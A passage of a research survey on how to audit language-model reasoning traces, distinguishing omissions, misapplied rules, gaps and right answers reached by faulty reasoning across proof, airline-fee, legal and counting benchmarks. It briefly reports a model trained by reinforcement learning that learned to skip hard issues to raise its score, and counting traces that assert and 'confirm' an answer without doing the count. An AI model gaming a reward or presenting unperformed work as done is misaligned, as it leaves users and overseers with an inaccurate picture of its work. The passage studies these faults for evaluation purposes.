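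Some solutions were mathematically complete but left out their sources. One adapted parts of a published paper almost line by line, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues still counted the solution as correct.

The faults also seem to be mixed on the problems that no system solved. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, told Castelvecchi that on some of these problems the systems lacked a critical idea for closing the last gap, and that on others they had the right overall approach but did not work out all the details.

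In the third batch, from October 2026, ProofCouncil received a passing grade on nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on seven. The other three systems received passing grades on four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining these results with the second batch, because the problems and the grading rules had changed. A proof could still pass with minor errors that were easy to correct.

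The new scale ran from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the system that passed three problems declined to answer five others and scored zero on each. A bad proof could therefore score lower than no proof, which gives systems an incentive not to submit unsound proofs.

### Do stronger models leave more gaps?

It would make sense if they did. As models make fewer miscalculations, the faults that remain may be concentrated in the hardest steps, where a model has no argument and writes as if one were obvious. The referees' complaints in First Proof fit this explanation. But the audits use such different categories that their results can't show a trend:

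| Audit | Best result | How the audit treats gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, olympiad problems | 30% of points | Two of its four classes include both gaps and errors |
| Guo and colleagues, school and university problems | 59.5% of proofs | A model assigns ten types, several of which can be either |
| Nader and colleagues, graduate graph theory | 81% of proofs | A proof is "incomplete" only if it stops early |
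| Gonzalez and colleagues, university problems | 86.4% of proofs | The scale measures how serious a fault is |
| Abouzaid and colleagues, research problems | 6 of 10 problems | The ratings depend on how easy a fault is to fix |

The human labels in Hard2Verify don't help either, since they mark gaps and errors alike as incorrect.

Comparisons within one study are more informative because the labels stay the same. Petrov and colleagues found that the original DeepSeek-R1 made more algebra and arithmetic errors than other models, whereas the May 2025 version made no critical ones. These errors therefore became rarer as the model improved, but this doesn't show that gaps replaced them, because logic faults include both gaps and errors.

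Guo and colleagues found that the mix of fault types was similar across models that proved between 14% and almost 60% of the problems. The two strongest models, both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had smaller shares of both logic violations, which are errors, and vague arguments, which are usually gaps. The shares of both types, and of incomplete proofs, tended to rise on harder problems. These results don't suggest that gaps steadily replace errors as models improve.

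Newer audits also tend to use harder problems, so a change in the share of gaps could come from the problems rather than the models. A fair comparison would give weak and strong models the same problems and have graders try to repair every fault.

First Proof's second batch would be a good place to start, because the referees recorded where each fault was and what was wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has already used these reports to build a test set of 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. Experts could apply the repair test to each fault in the set, although 13 flawed proofs would give only a rough estimate of the split between gaps and errors.

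## When a model breaks a set of rules, has it left rules out or applied them wrongly?

Omissions are easier to count in tasks with explicit rules than in proofs. An auditor can list the rules that a baggage bill or a tax return requires, then check the trace to see which ones the model applied and whether it applied them correctly.

Researchers who checked reasoning traces by hand found different mistakes in different tasks. In one study, models working out airline fees mostly left rules out, but on simple tax forms they applied nearly every rule and sometimes got one wrong. In a later study, models had to pick the relevant rules from a pool of 200, and they often left out some rules and misapplied others in the same answer.

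### Measuring partial rule-following

Partial rule-following means applying some of the rules that a task requires but not all of them. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RULEARENA*, measured it with three scores for each problem, alongside the accuracy of the final answer:

recall = required rules applied / required rules

precision = required rules applied / all rules applied

application correctness = rules applied correctly / all rules applied

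The $85 trace applies two of the three required baggage rules and omits the third, the surcharge, so its recall is 2/3. The two rules it applies are required, and it applies them correctly, so its precision and application correctness are each 2/2, but its accuracy is 0.

| Trace | Recall | Precision | Application correctness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation ($185) | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
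| Forgotten surcharge ($85) | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0 |
| Misstated surcharge ($115) | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Wrong free bag ($145) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Recall and application correctness distinguish the $85 trace from the $115 trace, but accuracy does not. A developer might fix the error in the $85 trace by reminding the model to check each bag's weight, but that reminder would not help with the error in the $115 trace.

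In the last trace, the model gives the passenger the free first bag that the airline offers only to members. This single mistake lowers all three scores because the model both leaves out the $40 fee and applies an offer it should have ignored. Zhou and colleagues found similar mix-ups in problems about basketball contracts. In one, a team with a payroll below the league's salary cap could offer a player about $8 million under one exception to the cap. The model used a similar exception for teams with higher payrolls, which allows about $12.8 million. A count of omissions therefore includes some cases in which the model applied the wrong rule in place of the right one.

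Recall also depends on who wrote the list of required rules. If the list includes the members' offer, because a careful clerk would check whether the passenger is a member, the full derivation has a recall of only 3/4 even though its answer is right.

### Airline fees, basketball contracts and taxes

Zhou and colleagues collected 95 rules from American Airlines' baggage policy, the NBA's regulations on contracts and trades, and US tax forms, and used them to write 816 problems. The prompt included the rules, so models did not have to remember them. For the airline and tax problems, a program computed the right answer and the steps towards it. For the NBA problems, annotators who knew the league's regulations wrote the cases and listed the relevant rules.

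The six models they tested date from 2024 and are long out of date, but few later studies separate omissions from misapplied rules so clearly. These are GPT-4o's average scores on the easiest problems in each area, without a worked example in the prompt:

| Problems | Precision | Application correctness | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.616 | 0.02 |
| NBA | 0.650 | Not measured | 0.446 | 0.40 |
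| Tax | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.42 |

On the airline problems, GPT-4o left out required rules about four times as often as it misapplied them. It omitted about 38% of the required rules and misapplied about 14% of the rules it used, or roughly 9% of those required. It got only 2 of the 100 bills right.

The tax results are nearly the reverse. GPT-4o left out none of the required rules but still got 58 of the 100 answers wrong, so it must have misapplied rules or made arithmetic errors. The prompts may explain the difference. The tax prompt worked like a checklist because it included the forms, with a blank for each figure and an instruction to calculate every one. The airline prompt included an instruction not to omit any bag, but it had no blank for each possible charge. Even with the forms, GPT-4o left out some rules on the hardest tax problems, which involved more forms. Its recall on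 those fell to 0.908 and its accuracy to zero.

In the NBA problems, GPT-4o applied fewer than half of the listed rules and still got 40% of the answers right. One reason is that it only had to decide whether a set of transactions was legal and, if not, name the transaction and team at fault. It could sometimes do this without going through every rule. The annotators had also listed every rule a person should consider in a comprehensive check, so some of the "missing" rules probably made no difference to the answer. The NBA recall of 0.446 is therefore not directly comparable with the airline recall of 0.616.

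The rules that models left out most often were mainly those that apply only under certain conditions, such as the fee for an oversized bag. The surcharge missing from the $85 trace is a typical example. Models were less likely to leave out the basic fees, which every bill includes.

Models tended to leave out and misapply some of the same rules. Two airline rules, the fee for a third bag and the extra free bag for passengers in one cabin class, were among the five with the lowest recall and the five with the lowest application correctness.

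It can also be unclear whether a model left a rule out or applied it wrongly. If a bag is both overweight and oversized, American Airlines charges only the higher of the two fees. For a bag with a $200 overweight fee and a $30 oversize fee, one model charged $230. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure to recall the "higher fee only" rule, but an annotator could also say that the model remembered both fees and combined them wrongly. Under the repair test, the $230 is an incorrect step either way.

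GPT-4o, rather than a person, read the traces and recorded which rules each model had applied. For the airline problems, it filled in a form with each bag's basic fee, oversize fee, overweight fee and total. If a trace gave only a bag's total, GPT-4o may have recorded fees as omitted when the model had included them in that total. The recall figures therefore estimate what the traces state, and may underestimate what the models took into account.

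### Can a reminder fix the omissions?

When Zhou and colleagues added one easy airline problem and its solution to the prompt, GPT-4o's recall on the easiest problems rose from 0.616 to 0.885, and its accuracy rose from 2% to 32%. The model could already apply many of the rules it had left out, so most of these omissions do not seem to reflect a lack of ability.

Having GPT-4o also write a program to calculate the bill removed arithmetic mistakes and raised accuracy further, to 44%. More than half of the bills were still wrong, because the programs also left out rules or applied them incorrectly.

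An example in the prompt can also lead models to use a rule they would otherwise leave out, but in the wrong cases. In the NBA problems, models never applied the rules on how much of a team's salary allowance a returning player uses up, unless the example included one. With such an example, they applied these rules in 23% of the cases that needed them, but only 20% of their uses were in such cases. On the harder NBA problems, the example raised recall for most models, but accuracy fell in 9 of 12 comparisons.

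An auditor who measured only recall would have called this an improvement. Precision alone would have shown that the rule was causing more mistakes than before, but not that models had previously ignored it.

### Why a few omissions ruin an answer

GPT-4o applied over 60% of the required airline rules but still got almost every bill wrong, since a bill is right only if every charge in it is right.

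Suppose a problem requires ten rules and a model recalls each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it recalls all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Suppose a model must follow ten rules and recalls each one independently with probability 0.9. Its average recall is 90%, but about two thirds of its traces omit at least one rule. If it also applies each recalled rule correctly with probability 0.95, the chance of a fully correct trace is (0.9 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 21%.

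Real omissions are not independent, however, and this can greatly change the share of complete traces. If a model always recalls the same nine of ten rules, its average recall is 90%, but none of its traces are complete. If it recalls all ten rules in 90% of problems and none in the rest, its average recall is still 90%, but 90% of its traces are complete. An average recall of 90% is therefore compatible with any share of complete traces from 0% to 90%.

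RuleArena's models kept missing the same conditional rules, which may be why GPT-4o's accuracy was so low relative to its recall. An audit should therefore report which rules were missing and the share of traces with no missing rule, as well as the average recall.

Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy rose almost in proportion to recall in the airline and NBA problems. In the tax problems, accuracy was zero whenever recall was below 0.95. A single miscalculation often made the final answer wrong, so accuracy improved noticeably only once application correctness was close to perfect.

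### Five rules among 200

The baggage problem has only three fees, but a company's policies may run to hundreds of rules with exceptions that override one another. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on rules like these. They extracted simple if-then rules from government reports, contracts, how-to guides and book summaries, then had a model complicate them over five rounds by adding conditions, exceptions, conflicts and requirements that nothing can override. The average rule grew from 18 words to 71.

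Each of the 96 test scenarios describes a situation in about 750 words and asks a question whose answer requires five of these rules. The model is given 200 rules and has to cite the ones it uses by number. Another model grades the answer out of 100 against a list of criteria written for that scenario, with no partial credit for any criterion.

GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 53.83 (95% confidence interval about 44 to 63), on the 48 scenarios in which all five rules came from the same type of source. On the other 48 scenarios, which mixed sources, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 50.27.

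Yu and colleagues report recall and "precision", which they define as the number of rules the model applied correctly divided by the number it cited. This differs from RuleArena's precision and is closer to application correctness, although citing an irrelevant rule also lowers Yu and colleagues' precision. If an answer cites the five required rules and misapplies two of them, its precision is 5/5 under RuleArena's definition and 3/5 under theirs.

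The models failed to cite at least one required rule in 72.2% of their answers and misapplied a cited rule in 54.9%. Many answers did both. Of the roughly 290 answers that cited all five rules, 65.6% still misapplied at least one. These counts imply approximately the following split:

| | Misapplied a cited rule | Misapplied none |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a required rule | 37% | 36% |
| Cited all five | 18% | 9% |

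Only about one answer in eleven had neither an omission nor a misapplied rule. The largest group of answers had both, so one label per answer would not describe this group.

Answers that cited every required rule were more likely to misapply one than answers that missed some (about 66% versus 51%). An answer that cites more rules has more chances to get one wrong, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that models apply each rule less accurately when they cite them all. If a model had an independent 19% chance of misapplying each of five rules, about 65% of its answers would contain a misapplied rule.

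In RuleWeaver, unlike RuleArena, recall only weakly predicted answer quality. Across scenarios, the average score had a rank correlation of 0.20 with recall and 0.66 with precision. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest recall on the same-source scenarios, at 72.9%, but scored 32.5. GPT-5.5 cited 69.2% of the required rules and scored over 20 points more. One explanation is that a model can cite a rule's number without working out what the rule implies.

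A rule that a model uses without citing it also counts as missing, so the 72.2% may overstate how often models overlooked a rule.

#### Faults that are neither omissions nor misapplied rules

Yu and colleagues describe three failures with quite different causes. In the first, a model worked through several rules about financial exposure but left out the one that turns the results into definite payments, so it described the payments as still undecided. As in the $85 trace, a rule is missing and the conclusion is wrong.

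In the second, unpaid fees earned interest unless the parties had a written agreement to delay payment. They had no such agreement, only an email promising a draft. The model cited the right rule but misapplied it. It reversed the exception and concluded that no interest was due because there was no written agreement, an error that adding lines to the trace could not fix.

In the third, a model correctly found that a corrected disclosure removed the need to notify anyone, but it ignored this finding when it assessed two later rules that the finding should have affected. It had cited all the relevant rules, and its treatment of each looked reasonable on its own.

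Yu and colleagues found this third problem, faults in how the model combined its steps, in 86.7% of answers, more often than any other type of fault. The average score also fell from 68.1 for scenarios whose longest chain of reasoning had two steps to 31.2 for those with four. Someone checking answers against a list of required rules would miss this kind of fault unless the list also recorded which results each rule depends on. For the baggage bill, "add the three charges" could be a separate entry, with the three fees as its inputs.

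#### How far to trust the figures

Yu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes wherever they could and set Gemini 3.1 Pro's to low. The models could still explain their answers, but most could not write a long trace first. They might well have missed fewer rules if they had been able to reason at greater length, so the figures are a poor guide to how the same models perform with reasoning fully on. Newer models have come out since.

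The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was also a model. People regraded 48 answers from each of five models, and their total scores mostly ranked the answers in a similar order to the grader's (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84). Pairs of people agreed with each other more closely (0.94 to 0.98). These checks covered only total scores. The 54.9% and 65.6% depend on the grader's judgments that particular rules were misapplied, and nobody reports how often a person would agree with those judgments.

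### When a model sees only the rules it needs

Models might miss rules because they cannot find them in a long list, or because they fail to use rules even when those rules are easy to find. Researchers can tell which explanation is right by removing everything irrelevant from the prompt.

Yu and colleagues tested three of their models with and without the rules they didn't need. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 58.5% of the required rules when it had to choose among 200, and 84.8% when the prompt contained only the five it needed. Searching through the list therefore explains much of the problem, but the model still left out about 15% of the required rules when it had no others to search through.

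Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with invented rules in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, a project also led by Bohan Yu. Under one rule, anyone who is happy goes to the forest, and under another, entering a forest sets you on fire. Nobody would guess these from common sense, so a model has to rely on the rules it receives. Some questions need a single rule, some need up to eight separate ones, and some need a chain of up to four steps, in which each conclusion triggers the next rule.

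Three models, including GPT-5.1, got between 74% and 90% of answers right on average when they saw only the rules they needed. They did worse when they had to find those rules among 100, and worse still among 1,000. Questions with chains of rules were the hardest. Given 1,000 rules in plain English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 83% of questions with a single rule, 86% of those with several separate rules and 64% of those with chains.

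Yu and colleagues write that showing only the required rules "isolates rule application". The MiniMax result suggests that the isolation is incomplete, since a model can ignore a rule even when it is shown only the required ones. The 10% to 26% of answers that were still wrong probably include both ignored and misapplied rules, and someone would have to read the traces to tell them apart.

In RuleArena, irrelevant rules reduced accuracy more than the added length did. Zhou and colleagues added tax forms filled with zeros to some of the easy problems, which made the prompts longer without changing the answers. The models became much less accurate, but adding the same amount of meaningless text made little difference.

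### Missed issues and wrong decisions in law

Legal reasoning is harder to score than a baggage bill, because lawyers have to work out which issues a case raises before they can apply any rules. An answer with no errors can still be useless to a client if it leaves out the main issue.

LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks that Guha, Nyarko and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to score the two separately. For tasks in which a model had to apply a rule and explain the result, a person with legal training gave each explanation two marks. One was for correctness, meaning the explanation contained no errors, such as a misstated rule or a wrong outcome. The other was for analysis, meaning it drew the necessary inferences from the facts. "The overweight rule applies, so she owes $185" would pass on correctness but fail on analysis, because it leaves out which bag is overweight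 and how the charges add up. The analysis mark mostly catches what this report calls justification gaps. It is less useful for finding missing rules, since the model is told which rule to apply.

Mishra and colleagues had people check 120 traces from four models on 30 questions about US civil procedure. Using the labels described earlier, the annotators recorded 59 wrong conclusions from false premises and 11 from incomplete ones. At first sight, this suggests that misapplied rules were about five times as common as omitted ones.

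The labels cannot support that conclusion, because 115 of the 131 faults that annotators recorded in individual premises were "misinterpretations", a category that covers both omitted and misapplied rules. Some unknown share of the 59 wrong conclusions may therefore have started with something the model left out.

The four annotators were students, not lawyers, but they could consult expert answers. Three of them labelled the same ten traces and agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.82.

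Mishra and colleagues noticed that much of each trace repeated the legal material in the question, and that most errors were in the smaller part where the model drew new inferences. Someone who only checks whether a trace mentions a rule may therefore be checking the easiest part of the model's work.

#### Scoring issues with a tree

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, separated omissions from errors more clearly. They used a model to convert more than 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues. Each tree has the plaintiff's claim at the top and branches into the narrower issues that the court had to settle first. Each issue includes one party's argument and the court's conclusion about it.

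In one case, a family sued an insurer that had refused to pay after a death. The insurer had to pay only if the death resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. To decide whether the cause was external, the court had to consider whether the person had choked or had died of an existing medical condition.

A model receives the facts and the claim and has to predict the court's order. It can score up to ten points:

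- It gets 5 points if the order is correct.
- It gets up to 2 points for coverage, or 2/N for each of the N issues below the top that it mentions.
- It gets up to 3 points for correctness, or 3/N for each of those issues that it mentions and decides as the court did.

Suppose a case has four issues. A trace mentions three, decides two of them correctly and predicts the wrong order. It gets 1.5 points for coverage, 1.5 for correctness and none for the order, for a total of 3. A developer can see from the separate scores that the model missed one issue and got another wrong.

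People can apply this scheme reliably. Two groups of licensed lawyers independently scored the same 44 answers, and their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. This is high for legal judgements, probably in large part because the lawyers had a list of issues and did not have to decide for themselves what a complete answer would contain. Model judges agreed with the lawyers less well and were more lenient, as they tended to accept a similar legal argument as equivalent when the lawyers did not.

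The list can be unfair to a model. In a sample of cases from the training data, about 5% of the issues were arguments with no basis in the facts, which the court had rejected for lack of evidence. A model that reads only the facts has little reason to raise such an argument, but leaving it out would still count as an omission. The researchers corrected errors in the test cases by hand, so this problem should affect their results less.

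GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models tested, with 5.71 points out of 10. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 addressed the right issue but reached the wrong conclusion because it relied on a paramedic's report that pointed to choking. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a smaller model, never listed the three conditions for an insured accident, and its analysis moved on to irrelevant points.

Lee and colleagues then found that models were less likely to decide an issue correctly if they had missed all the narrower issues beneath it, and less likely still if they had considered those issues and got one wrong. This is a correlation, and difficult cases may cause both kinds of fault. But it fits the way legal arguments work, because a wrong decision on a narrower issue gives someone a reason to reach the wrong conclusion, while someone who skips the issue may still guess the right one.

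#### Training a model to be correct can make it less complete

Lee and colleagues also used their score to train a small model, Gemma-3-4B, by reinforcement learning. After training, the model got more of the orders and issues right but covered fewer issues.

This is surprising because the score rewards coverage, and mentioning an issue never directly loses points, even if the model decides it wrongly. Lee and colleagues suggest that mistakes on narrow issues lead to mistakes on the broader ones above them, and eventually to the wrong order, which loses five points. The model may have learned that it scores better overall by sticking to easier issues.

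An auditor who measured only a model's accuracy on the issues it considers would miss the issues it skips. Suppose a model considers eight of ten issues and gets six right, for an accuracy of 75%. After training, it also skips the two it used to get wrong, and its accuracy rises to 100%. It has learned nothing about those two issues, and a client would no longer know that they exist.

Giving the model relevant laws and precedents, by contrast, improved coverage, issue correctness and the final order. They seem to help by serving as a checklist of what the model needs to cover, as the tax forms may have done in RuleArena.

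### Did the model actually use the rule?

All of these scores describe what a model wrote, which may differ from what it did. The model may have used a rule that it left out of its trace, or cited a rule that it didn't use.

The bare total, "The bags come to $185", shows the first problem. It mentions none of the three fees, so its recall is 0/3, but a model is unlikely to arrive at exactly $185 without using the fees unless it got the answer elsewhere. The hinted derivation shows the second problem, since it has perfect scores even though its answer came from the note.

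The final answer sometimes shows whether the model left a rule out or applied it wrongly. The $85 trace omits the surcharge, and its answer is exactly $100 too low, as one would expect if the model had ignored the rule. The answer does not help when it is right, or when it is a yes or no that a model could reach in many ways.

In those cases, a researcher can change the rule and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the researcher raises the extra fee for an overweight bag from $100 to $130. A model that uses the rule should then answer $215.

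| | Answer changes to $215 | Answer stays at $185 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the surcharge | The model used the rule, as the trace suggests | The model cited the rule, but the new fee did not affect its answer |
| Trace does not mention the surcharge | The model used the rule silently | The model's answer does not depend on the fee in the prompt |

If the answer stays at $185, the model may have taken it from a hint or remembered the airline's usual fees. A model could well have remembered the rules in studies that use public documents, such as American Airlines' price list, but not in studies that use invented rules. When Yu and colleagues removed the required rules from a system they had built on a small model, its accuracy fell, often to zero. This is good evidence that the system relied on those rules, but they did not report the same test for the other models in their study.

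Changing a rule is usually more informative than deleting it. A model that finds no overweight charge in the prompt may supply one from memory or point out that the price list seems incomplete. Deleting a rule can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the rule's content. The models tested in RuleArena did worse when the prompt contained irrelevant tax forms, so deleting an irrelevant rule might improve an answer by removing a distraction. If changing a fee moves the answer from $185 to $215, that is hard to explain the same way, because $215 is exactly what the new fee should produce.

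The researcher also has to choose a case where the rule affects the answer. Raising the oversize fee from $30 to $50 should not change the bill for a bag that already has a $200 overweight fee, since only the higher fee applies. A model that follows the rules will give the same answer, even though it took the oversize fee into account, while a model that wrongly adds the two fees will go from $230 to $250. To test whether a model considers the free bag for members, the researcher would have to make the passenger a member, because the offer doesn't affect anyone else's bill.

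One run of each prompt is not enough, because models can give different answers to the same question. If a model answers $185 in 18 of 20 runs with the original fee and $215 in 17 of 20 with the new one, the rule almost certainly affects its answers. If it switches between $85 and $185 under the original prompt, it probably applies the surcharge only some of the time, and a single trace would wrongly suggest that it always or never does.

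Such a test shows whether a rule influences the answer, but not whether the model applies it as written. A model that charged the overweight fee twice would also give a different answer when the fee changed.

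## How often does a right answer come with a faulty trace?

A model can reach a right answer through a faulty trace. Many auditors start with wrong answers, since those clearly involve a mistake, but an audit of only wrong answers will miss these traces. Published estimates of the share of right answers with faulty traces range from under 1% to almost 90%. They vary so much because some problems were far harder than others and the researchers counted different things as faults.

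### When the answer and the trace disagree

Suppose a model swaps the fees for the first and second bags and writes, "The first bag costs $45. The second costs $40. One bag is overweight, which adds $100. The total is $185." The total is right because the two mistakes cancel out. But the same model would charge a passenger with one bag $5 too much, so a developer would want to know about the swap.

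There are four combinations of answer and trace, judging the trace by the steps before the answer:

| | No fault in the steps | A fault in the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The full derivation of $185 | The swapped fees, or the bare total of $185 |
| Wrong answer | Steps that reach $185, then an answer of $158 | The forgotten surcharge ($85) or the misstated surcharge ($115) |

An audit of wrong answers covers only the bottom row. It can show which faults lead to wrong answers, but not how often those faults occur.

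*The Answer Is Not the Argument* audits 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists labelled 174 of them, two language models separately debated the labels for all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) had an error in the trace. All 83 solutions with wrong answers also had one, so an audit of only those would have missed 24 of the 107 faulty traces.

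Of the 24 errors, eight were in lines of thought that the model was only exploring or later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were errors in calculation or algebra that did not affect the conclusion. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One of these concerned whether a certain resonance frequency would go up or down when a mute is put on a violin's bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude, not the frequency.

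These numbers are uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 traces. The labellers also had access to the right answers, which may have made them less suspicious of traces that reached those answers.

The physics audit did not count a missing justification as an error, but a prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tells a model judge to treat skipped steps as flaws even if the answer is right. The bare total of $185 would pass the audit and fail under this prompt. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) presents olympiad problems that models solved through flawed reasoning. It uses a model judge that rejects a proof for any miscalculation or logical flaw, however harmless.

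Researchers can also derive the categories from the traces. For *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro used 680 responses to 170 mathematics questions to draft a list of ways that flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Human annotators then classified the responses and could add new types. They discarded any response beyond their expertise, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

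An audit of right answers also depends on the answer key. The physics researchers reviewed 99 questions closely and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. An auditor who trusted the key would have misclassified some traces.

### School mathematics, checked by a program

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided disagreements between annotators by using problems that a program can check. They trained small models (124 million parameters each) on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each step needs.

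In one problem, the task is to count the organs in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), and the marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. Numbers start again from 0 after 22, so 39 becomes 16. A correct trace works out 21 manatees, 21 glands per manatee, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 organs in total.

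The checker accepts a trace as valid if it defines every quantity before using it, uses the right quantities at each step, makes no arithmetic mistakes and ends with the quantity in the question. Puduppully and colleagues trained their main model only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, including longer ones:

| Operations | Right, valid trace | Right, invalid trace | Wrong, valid trace | Wrong, invalid trace | Right answers with an invalid trace |
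|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,154 | 256 | 132 | 554 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 1,626 | 750 | 109 | 1,611 | 31.6% |

The last column rises steeply because the share of traces that were invalid grew from 1% at 15 operations to 20% at 20 and 58% at 23. Invalid traces did not become more likely to reach the right answer. At 15 operations 41% of them did, though there were only 49 invalid traces at that length, and at both 20 and 23 operations about 32% did.

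An audit of only the wrong answers would therefore have missed at least about a third of the invalid traces at all three lengths, even at 15 operations, where only about one in 200 right answers had an invalid trace.

The checker marks some traces with wrong answers as valid, mostly because it tests whether a step uses the right quantities but not whether it combines them correctly. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. A human annotator would call these steps incorrect. Errors like this explain all 20 of the valid traces with wrong answers at 15 operations, and 124 of the 132 at 20 operations.

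#### Faults that only show against the problem

Puduppully and colleagues divide invalid traces into two groups. Syntactic failures, which include malformed lines, undefined symbols and arithmetic errors, can be found from the trace alone. A trace with a semantic failure has none of these errors, and its fault shows only when someone compares it with the problem. Among right answers with invalid traces, semantic failures made up 95% at 15 operations, 78% at 20 and 51% at 23.

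Some of the syntactic failures look minor, such as one where the model wrote a capital U for a quantity it had defined as a lowercase u, which a human reader might dismiss as a typo. Counting only semantic failures lowers the share of right answers with an invalid trace at 23 operations from 31.6% to 16.2%. None of the invalid traces with right answers failed because of an arithmetic error, so an annotator who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

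Nearly all the semantic failures involved a step that used the wrong quantity. At 23 operations there were 377 of these, and the answer survived for one of four reasons:

- In 234 traces, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result.
- In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value affected later steps but the answer still came out right.
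- In 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

In one of the 20, the model gave 15 for a quantity that should have been 6. The problem then required adding 5 to this quantity, subtracting the original quantity from the result and multiplying the difference by 9. The difference is 5 whatever the quantity is, so the mistake did not affect the answer.

Mistakes probably cancel out more often in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, such as calculating an airline bill, because iGSM has only 23 possible values and zeros are common. The 31.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for other tasks.

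Under the repair test, a step that uses the wrong quantity is incorrect, but the cause can be a missing step. In one trace, the model never worked out how many organs a woodpecker had. When it needed this number, it wrote in the correct value, zero, but named another quantity, and the checker flagged the wrong name.

#### Traces without unneeded steps

The researchers who created iGSM noticed that their models calculated only what the question required, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the models may partly have been copying their training data, which contained no unneeded steps. When they trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

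They also kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In training, the question had always been about the last quantity in the chain. When the new question was about an earlier one, such as the manatee's salivary glands, the model sometimes went on to calculate the marsh's organs anyway. At 20 operations, the share of right answers with an unneeded step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%.

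More than 90% of the traces still had no unneeded steps, so the model mostly adapted to the new question, though a concise trace is weaker evidence of planning than it seems.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can easily get a yes-or-no question right for the wrong reason. Suppose a passenger needs a ticket and a passport to board but has only the ticket. A model that says she can't board because she has no ticket gives the right answer and a false reason.

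In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested models on much longer problems of this kind. They wrote facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and asked the models whether a statement followed from them. For half the questions, they altered one necessary fact so that the statement no longer followed. Each statement had only one proof, so a sound explanation of a "no" had to identify the altered fact.

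On the hardest problems, with chains of 22 rules, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "no" to 84 of the 100 unprovable questions. It gave these reasons:

| Reason for answering "no" | Answers |
|---|---|
| The fact that was actually missing | 34 |
| Other facts, which were in fact provable | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete proof | 15 |
| No reasoning, only the answer | 14 |

By the repair test, 21 of these explanations were incorrect and 29 were incomplete. The count of incomplete explanations may be too high because the researchers could see only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning. GPT-5.5 also classified the explanations, and the researchers checked 10% of the problems by hand.

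DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full traces are available and look worse. The model correctly answered "no" 91 times but named the missing fact in only 11% of those traces. It also wrongly claimed that 97 of the 100 provable statements lacked support. A model that always answered "no" would have done about as well, so the 91 right answers are almost no evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the rules.

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found a similar problem with counting. They gave models strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. Each model counted reliably up to a certain length, which they call its counting capacity, and accuracy collapsed beyond it. With help from a language model, they classified 697 traces with wrong answers and 305 with right answers near or above the model's capacity.

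In 434 of the 697 traces with wrong answers, a reader could not derive the model's number from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a method without carrying it out. In others, the model gave a number before counting anything and then "confirmed" it. Some of the 434 had been cut off before they finished, and in 140 of the 697 traces the model recounted until it reached its token limit.

Of 80 right answers at lengths above a model's capacity, 30 came with no actual count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. This trace has a justification gap, because a reader could repair it by adding the rest of the count. The share is probably not typical of right answers in general, since the models usually failed at these lengths.

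In another common fault, the model counted its own written copy of the sequence, or a numbered list it had written, instead of the items in the prompt. This happened in 247 of the traces with wrong answers. An annotator who read the trace without the prompt might find no mistake in the counting.

### Wrong answers without a false equation

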